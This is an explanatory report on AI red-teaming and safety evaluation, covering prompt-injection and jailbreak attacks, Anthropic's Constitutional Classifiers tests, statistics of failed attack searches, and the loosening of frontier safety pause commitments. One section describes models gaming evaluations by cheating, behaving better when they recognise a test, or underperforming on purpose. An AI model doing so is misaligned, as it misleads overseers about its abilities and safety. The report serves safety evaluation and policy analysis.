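# What an AI developer should do once AI systems find attacks on its safety evaluations better than human red-teamers

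## What red-teaming can show, and what changes when an AI does it better

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its flaws before others do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined it for AI as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic red-team their models before release and treat the attackers' failures as part of the evidence that release is safe. For years, human attackers' failures counted most. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported an AI system that beat human attackers on some of these tests, which changes what a developer may conclude when people fail to break a model.

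### Safeguards and the people who attack them

Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises a user's email. The company wants it to keep the messages private and refuse to help with fraud. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from causing harm. One kind is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Another is a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers can also restrict access, such as by checking users' identities and banning accounts.

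A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so anyone who has one can get help across that field without finding another. In a prompt injection, the user does nothing wrong, and the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of an email assistant. A stranger sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it because it cannot reliably separate its user's wishes from the text it reads. In a harmless version, the instruction is to end every summary with praise for a certain pizzeria. If the praise appears in a summary, the tester has found a flaw that a thief could also exploit.

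The testers may be employees, outside specialists or members of the public. Some developers run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Testers can write their attacks by hand, generate them with software, or combine the two. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) described automated attackers as able to produce many attacks but poor at varying them, because they tended to repeat known attacks or produce new ones that did not work. An AI red-teamer, as this report uses the term, is an AI system that designs, tries and refines attacks on another AI system with little human help.

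Developers use safety evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to train further, use or release. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions that every model answers. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, but red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing and find kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

### Two meanings of "attack on a safety evaluation"

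An "attack on a safety evaluation" can mean two things. In one, a person or another AI attacks the tested model and gets past the safeguard being evaluated, and the developer learns of a real flaw. In the other, the tested model defeats the evaluation. It may cheat to get a good score, recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, or underperform on purpose so that the developer underrates its abilities. The developer then has a false result and may not know it.

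Better attackers help a developer find gaps in a safeguard, but they don't solve the problem of a model that behaves well only under test, because such a model could make their failures misleading too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the two problems separately. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one contains a claim about the competence of the red team and another that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment. The support for the second claim includes the judgement that language models did not appear able to fake good conduct reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement concerned the models of early 2025, and a developer has to reassess it for each new model.

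### The inference from human failure

The reasoning behind human red-teaming is that if skilled people with time, money and a motive try to get past a safeguard and fail, attackers no stronger than they are will probably fail too.

Clymer and colleagues describe what this requires in practice. Their hypothetical developer is worried about novices, defined as people with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer hires red-teamers who are skilled at evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and gives them at least the resources and information a novice would have. For each red-teamer, it plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent. It uses these curves to estimate how much time the safeguards would add for a real attacker and how many attackers would give up. The aim is to make misuse require more time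 and resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues see security in general the same way, arguing that no system can withstand an attacker with enough resources.

This argument depends on how the testers compare with the attackers the developer fears. Clymer and colleagues say a developer needs separate evidence that its red-teamers are more competent on average than individual novices, have as many resources, and are well motivated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort.

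The crossover is the point at which an AI red-teamer finds more flaws, or more serious ones, than human red-teamers on a given test. After it, a developer can no longer infer that attackers will fail because human red-teamers did. For example, a developer might find that its best human red-teamer needed 100 hours to get one forbidden answer, and assume that a novice would need at least as long. If an AI red-teamer gets the answer in an hour, a novice with a comparable AI no longer needs to be skilled, and the 100-hour figure badly overstates the protection.

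The inference still holds for attackers who have no such AI, so how much a developer has lost depends on who else has one or soon will. If the developer trained its AI in-house and keeps it private, outsiders may have nothing as good for a time, but rival developers can build their own, thieves can steal one, and publicly available models improve. The developer can also benefit by using the AI on its own red team. If the AI searches hard and finds no attacks, the inference is stronger than before because it covers attackers up to the AI's level of skill.

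Human red-teamers' failure to find attacks may become weaker evidence of safety even before an AI outperforms them on a particular test. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that attack success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target, so attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may succeed less often against stronger models. Their attackers were language models that imitated human methods, so applying the result to people is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, a developer whose human testers fail more often each year cannot attribute all of that change to its safeguards.

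### How much a failed search proves

A developer can check a successful attack by running it again and having a second person read the answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming a type of "existence proof". A failed search doesn't show whether there was nothing to find or the searchers missed something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an absence of findings doesn't mean the risk is low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources.

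If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is approximately the 95% upper bound on the success rate after *n* failures in a row, and statisticians call it the rule of three. For 3,000 failed attempts, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

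For tests of ordinary size, the upper bound is high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a public benchmark with 520 prompts. If none of them draws a harmful answer, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still give none on such a test 59% of the time.

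An attacker cares about the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. The table compares the tester's bound with the attacker's chance of success.

| Independent attempts | 95% upper bound if all fail | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 0.1% |
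|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 700 | 0.43% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.99% |

Both columns in the row for 3,000 attempts come from the same equation. A tester who has failed 3,000 times can put the success rate per attempt at 0.1% or less, but an attacker with 3,000 attempts will almost certainly get through if the rate is 0.1%. A low success rate per attempt is poor protection against anyone who can automate attacks, unless another safeguard, such as account bans, limits the number of attempts.

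However, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a harmful answer. Kaur compares how well each distinguishes a feared rate of harm from a rate half as high. When the feared rate is 1%, finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, because some harmful answers would be expected at that rate. Below a feared rate of about 0.13%, a single harmful answer provides more evidence, and as the rate falls further, the clean result soon provides almost none. It is uncertain whether the most serious kinds of misuse fall in that range, because their base rates are largely unmeasured.

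These calculations assume independent attempts, but a good attacker learns from earlier ones. By Kaur's count, a red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a new start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Three red-teamers who send 1,000 messages each have run three trials. If all three fail, the exact calculation behind the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that such a campaign succeeds less than 63% of the time. The attacker's formula may also understate the danger, because the chance of success can rise as the attacker learns, and it overstates the danger when the attacker keeps trying variants of one hopeless idea.

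Adaptive attackers can nonetheless provide very good evidence. Kaur shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how differently an attacker fares against unsafe and acceptable models. If a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failure tells the developer as much as a clean result on a benchmark of about 4,400 prompts aimed at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, five failures provide less evidence than that single one. These percentages are illustrative. To measure real ones, a developer would have to run its attacker against a model it knows to be unsafe and one it considers acceptable, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory publishes even the rate for the unsafe model. An AI red-teamer makes such trials easier to repeat, since a developer can restart it at will. But copies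 of one system may share the same blind spots, so ten failures by ten copies could provide much less evidence than failures in ten independent trials.

### What a crossover covers

In July 2026, *GPT-Red* presented an AI red-teamer that OpenAI had trained. On a set of prompt-injection scenarios for which human red-teamers had already written attacks, its average attack success rate was higher than theirs. A footnote adds that this does not make it universally better than they are. That caution is right, because such a result applies only to the test, budget and target used.

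Attack success rates, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which an attack works, are easy to compare incorrectly. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates are comparable only if they rest on the same assumptions about the attacker, the same number of tries and an equally reliable judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. They examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 answers per question in which to succeed and the second had only one. Judge errors can also distort the comparison. In one of their worked examples, two systems both fail in half of all cases, but their average measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

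Budgets are also hard to compare, because an afternoon of a specialist's work and an afternoon of computing have no natural common unit. A developer that wants to know what real attackers could do should probably compare costs in money, because attackers have to pay them. The result may also depend on the target. *GPT-Red* succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, so an AI might overtake people on an old model but not on its successor. People may also keep their lead where the main difficulty is recognising harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on human specialists to judge answers about medicine and about chemical or biological weapons that neither the team nor a language model could assess.

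A developer that finds a crossover on one of its own tests has three main responses, which it can combine. It can pause development, usually by halting only some training, testing or release while the rest continues. It can strengthen its safeguards by repairing them against the attacks the AI red-teamer finds, then testing again. It can also have independent evaluators examine the model and the developer's own evidence about it.

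## 2022 to 2025: human attackers as the measure of a safeguard

Two large studies of red-teaming for language models appeared in 2022. One used a language model as the attacker and the other used several hundred people. For the next three years, developers relied mainly on human attackers to test whether a safeguard was good enough.

### The first studies

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues wanted to find a chatbot's failures before its users did. They hoped to avoid cases like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist messages. Testers usually wrote their questions by hand, which was expensive and limited how many they could try. Perez and colleagues instead had a language model write the questions, passed them to a chatbot, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The attacker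 and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training).

The simplest attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacker by rewarding it for offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Another version, which they kept closer to its original way of writing, did about as well as paid human adversaries, and its questions were about as varied as theirs.

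So an AI had roughly matched people on one test four years before the crossovers of 2026. But the test used only single opening questions in casual conversation, and the human questions came from an older dataset written to attack other chatbots, so their writers had no chance to adapt to Gopher. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing. They found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers, and took this to suggest that people and models find different failures.

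For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly over a short conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on twelve models without knowing which one they faced. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and had four levels of safety measures.

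The main finding was that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew. Size made no clear difference to the other models. Models that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful ones were the hardest to attack overall, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

The study also showed that human judgements of an attack's success could be unreliable. Three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks again, and their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement rose to 0.49. They also could not tell whether the crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge answers on those subjects.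 Later tests of the most serious harms therefore used more experienced attackers and scored the answers against fixed lists of facts.

### What Anthropic's policy required

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic pledged to pause training if safeguards fell behind, and not to deploy models at the third level, ASL-3, if they showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk under adversarial testing by world-class red-teamers". It contrasted this deployment pledge with merely promising to do red-teaming, because a bad result would block release.

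Under this condition, a model could pass if the best red-teamers Anthropic could find discovered no meaningful risk, even if a better attacker would have. Anthropic had not yet written the rules for ASL-4, but expected they might require methods that did not exist, such as studying a model's inner workings to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. This suggests that, even in 2023, the company did not expect red-teaming to be enough for much more capable models.

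Version 2.0 followed in October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By version 2.2, in May 2025, the condition no longer mentioned world-class red-teamers. Red-teaming now had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what other available tools allow.

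This threshold was looser, since a safeguard could pass even if red-teamers occasionally got dangerous information out of the model. But the standard of comparison had also changed, from the best human testers to real attackers with the resources they could realistically get. Once attackers can buy or build an AI red-teamer, it counts as one of those resources, and a test by unaided people no longer meets the condition. In 2025 that was still hypothetical, and Anthropic's most important evidence came from people.

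### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

That evidence came from tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that Anthropic built mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic trains the classifiers on large numbers of harmless and harmful examples that a language model writes using these rules. One classifier checks the user's input, while another checks the protected model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

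*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them became active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting a safeguarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading program counted an answer if it scored at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards.

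Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across several reports. The mean estimate of time spent red-teaming was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but it relied partly on self-reported hours and may be too high. The test is usually summarised as more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming.

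The system that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, so it was not a usable product. One report also appeared to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, but the error would have worked just as well for a real attacker. An easier set of ten questions could also have produced a universal jailbreak, since only four reports contained answers to the hardest question, while more than thirty contained answers to the easiest.

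Anthropic then built classifiers that refused far less and tested them automatically. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web article about the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Some of the attempts were designed to get past classifiers, but Anthropic had prepared them all in advance, and no attacker was reading the replies and trying again. The 4.4% therefore does not show how well a determined person would do.

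From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak its safeguards by getting a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four individuals or teams succeeded in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. One had found a universal jailbreak, and another had found one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two had combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

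The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed them.

The public challenge makes the earlier bounty's clean result look less impressive. If one in 339 such people can find a universal jailbreak, there is about a 58% chance that a group of 183 would include nobody who could. This estimate is rough because the classifiers, questions and rewards differed between the tests.

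### How Anthropic used the results

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and explained in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) why it considered them sufficient. The report focuses mainly on people who have no expertise in weapons and would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Getting those answers would require a universal jailbreak that kept working.

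Anthropic used the public challenge to argue that these jailbreaks are hard to find. It estimated that the four winners had each worked for at least 33 hours, and for 50 hours on average. Even those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth. Anthropic also used the 50-hour average to judge its bug bounty, calculating that the top reward of $26,000 would pay a skilled red-teamer about $520 an hour.

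The argument also depended on how quickly Anthropic could repair the safeguard. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, trained a new classifier on variations of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate per prompt fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to produce and an hour or two to evaluate, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

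Anthropic gave no formula for this estimate, but the share of days on which a public jailbreak works is roughly the time it takes to notice and fix each one, divided by the time between discoveries. If noticing and fixing a jailbreak takes two days, then one working day in ten corresponds to a new jailbreak every twenty days. If an AI red-teamer helped the public find a new one every two days and fixes took just as long as before, the model would be exposed almost all the time.

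Anthropic also considered attackers who find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret. It thought the jailbreak was unlikely to help them for long, because they would have to find it well before bounty hunters and everyone else searching. That is reasonable when all the searchers have similar abilities, but much less so if an attacker has a far better AI than the others.

Anthropic acknowledged other gaps in the report. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false alarms. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system participants had attacked, but those attacks were not aimed at the release candidate. Anthropic also wrote that it could not put a well-founded number on the overall risk. It interpreted its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely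 paths to harm, not complete protection.

Anthropic still used human red-teamers when it developed a more efficient successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit the red-teamers with making it possible to analyse the system's robustness, and also thank the British and American government institutes for AI testing and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of it.

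### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

Anthropic's argument was qualitative, but a developer can turn the same kind of evidence into a number. It needs to do so only once a model has dangerous abilities. Until then, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains, it can base its safety case on what the model is unable to do. Clymer and colleagues set out the calculation for a model that does have such abilities:

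1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Red-teamers work through the requests against the clock. The developer does not ban their accounts, which would interrupt the test, but adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.
3. The developer combines the results into *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.
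4. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given time with an unguarded assistant, *p*₍pre₎. The developer then delays this curve by the time lost to safeguards. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per week, *p*₍post₎(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₍pre₎(*r*/*Q*). In words, attackers get as far as before, but *E*(*r*) later.
5. The expected harm per year is *aD*∫*p*(*t*)*f*(*t*)d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this with the guarded assistant and with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, and the developer compares it with a limit.

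An invented example shows what happens when jailbreaks become quicker to find. Suppose that 100 people a year start a project that takes eight weeks with an unguarded assistant and 24 weeks without one. Every four weeks, half of those still working give up. One in ten of those who finish succeeds in causing harm. Without any assistant, there would be 0.16 successes a year.

| Time to find a universal jailbreak | People who finish per year | Successes per year | Successes added by the assistant |
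|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Four weeks | 12.5 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| One week | 21.0 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| One day | 24.4 | 2.44 | 2.28 |
| No safeguards | 25.0 | 2.50 | 2.34 |

With a delay of four weeks, the safeguards remove just over half of the risk that the assistant would otherwise add, but with a delay of one day they remove less than 3%. A developer with a limit of 1.5 added successes a year could release the model in the first case but not in the second, even though the model and its safeguards are the same. The exact numbers depend on how patient the attackers are, and Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with very uncertain inputs. But any delay that is short compared with the whole project will deter few people.

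Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards that fail after release. The red team keeps searching for attacks, and if the forecast risk gets too high, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. A month is therefore fast enough in that example, but it would be too slow for harms that an attacker could cause within days. If an AI finds a new jailbreak after every repair, the developer may have no option except to restrict access.

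The method can include AI attackers, because Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers use any resource available to a novice, including other AI models. If novices can get an AI red-teamer, the testers must have one too, and the resulting *E*(*r*) may be much smaller.

### Whether red-teaming is too loosely defined

A risk estimate of this kind depends on the quality of the red-teaming behind it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued that red-teaming was too vaguely defined to be reassuring. They examined six exercises, including the 2022 studies by DeepMind and Anthropic, and surveyed 104 research papers. Organisations used "red-teaming" for work with very different aims, attackers and levels of access. They also had no standard for what to publish, so outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had fixed the problems found.

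All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues saw a conflict of interest here, since a company's own team will probably never recommend blocking a release, and outside testers usually lack the power to block one. They concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

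They wanted developers to keep using it, because in every case it had revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They wrote a list of questions for developers to answer, such as which threat the exercise covers, what counts as success, whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, and whether anyone could repeat it.

The Constitutional Classifiers tests were less vague. They had fixed sets of questions, scoring rules, known rewards and estimates of the hours worked, so a developer can repeat such a test on its next system and compare the results. This was hardly possible when success depended on a crowdworker's opinion. Exact scores can still be misleading, however. Sharma and colleagues found that the best participants in the bounty had mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and that many of their high-scoring answers were much less useful than those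 of an unguarded model. In the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on one question, although Anthropic found that fixing this would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

Scoring also leaves open what result should stop a release. Anthropic wrote "highly unlikely" in its policy and gave no number of hours or answered questions at which a safeguard would fail. The risk limit that Clymer and colleagues propose would fill this gap, but only if the developer set it before seeing the results. Scored tests do let a developer compare attackers directly, by keeping the questions and the scoring the same and replacing the people with an AI, as Anthropic did with its bug bounty in 2026.

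## 2023 to February 2026: promises to pause, and their weakening

A safeguard test changes little unless a bad result can stop training or release. Starting in 2023, developers promised in their frontier safety policies that a bad result would do so. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the first companies to make such a promise, replaced it with a much more conditional one.

### If-then commitments

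In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance and promises to pause training or release of any model that has it until certain safeguards are ready. Anthropic's policy, for example, names the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make biological or chemical weapons. The developer can continue if tests show that a new model lacks the ability, or if the safeguards are ready.

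In September 2023, ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, proposed that each developer adopt a policy stating which AI abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic's policy of the same month required a temporary pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

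People who disagree about when AI will develop dangerous abilities can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic also hoped that its policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launch, that rivals would copy the policy, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act.

The developer has to measure both the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. If it underestimates the ability, the commitment never takes effect. If its red-teamers are weaker than real attackers, it may judge inadequate safeguards to be adequate. When AI systems overtake human red-teamers at finding attacks, the model's ability doesn't change, and the main effect is on the judgement about its safeguards.

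In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments extended the if-then structure to much of the industry, but they were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds.

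### What happens if a rival goes ahead

A developer loses the most by stopping when its rivals carry on, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made allowances for this. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until February 2026, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation to the US government.

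OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a system at either level without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

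The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It describes some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little for society if only one company adopted them. Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies do something similar.

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these because it requires confirmation and sets a minimum level of safeguards. But that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so if those were very weak, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal, as long as it judged that overall risk would not rise much. OpenAI would also need a fair way to compare the two sets of safeguards. If it tested both only with human attackers, they might seem equally strong even if an AI red-teamer could break one far faster than the other.

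### How Anthropic replaced its pledge

Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy before it dropped the pledge. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.0 (October 2024) doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. The same version dropped a numerical safety margin between current models and the thresholds, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

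Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are convincing. But the changes to testing also left more to the company's judgement. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic calls the industry recommendations its "north star" but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

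Much of the rest of the policy is about disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report's analysis is adequate and what to do next. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

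The new policy still contains commitments to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The commitments also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
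| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one competitor has such a model, or is close to one, and cannot make that argument | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgement |

A single careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both commitments, and there could easily be one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

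Anthropic can still pause when its policy does not require it to. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic added in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. It called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing.

The definition of a highly capable model has also changed. Under version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define measurably. In October 2026 it thought its systems might be able to automate such research as soon as early 2027.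 *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news article written by an AI and reviewed by a human editor, repeats a claim that Anthropic's stock-market filing already described the threshold as met by 10 November. This is weak, second-hand evidence, but if the claim is right, whether Anthropic must delay now depends entirely on its competitors.

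### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such trials finish. When in doubt, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards. But a company unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold will struggle to persuade rivals or governments to act.

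Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest of RAND's security levels for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its pledge by writing easier requirements for its policy's higher levels, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

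The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement in which the company gave the same reason and also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

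### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics objected both to the new policy and to Anthropic's abandoning the old one. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In a second post under the same title, thezvi argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He describes version 3.0 there as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company to use its discretion well.

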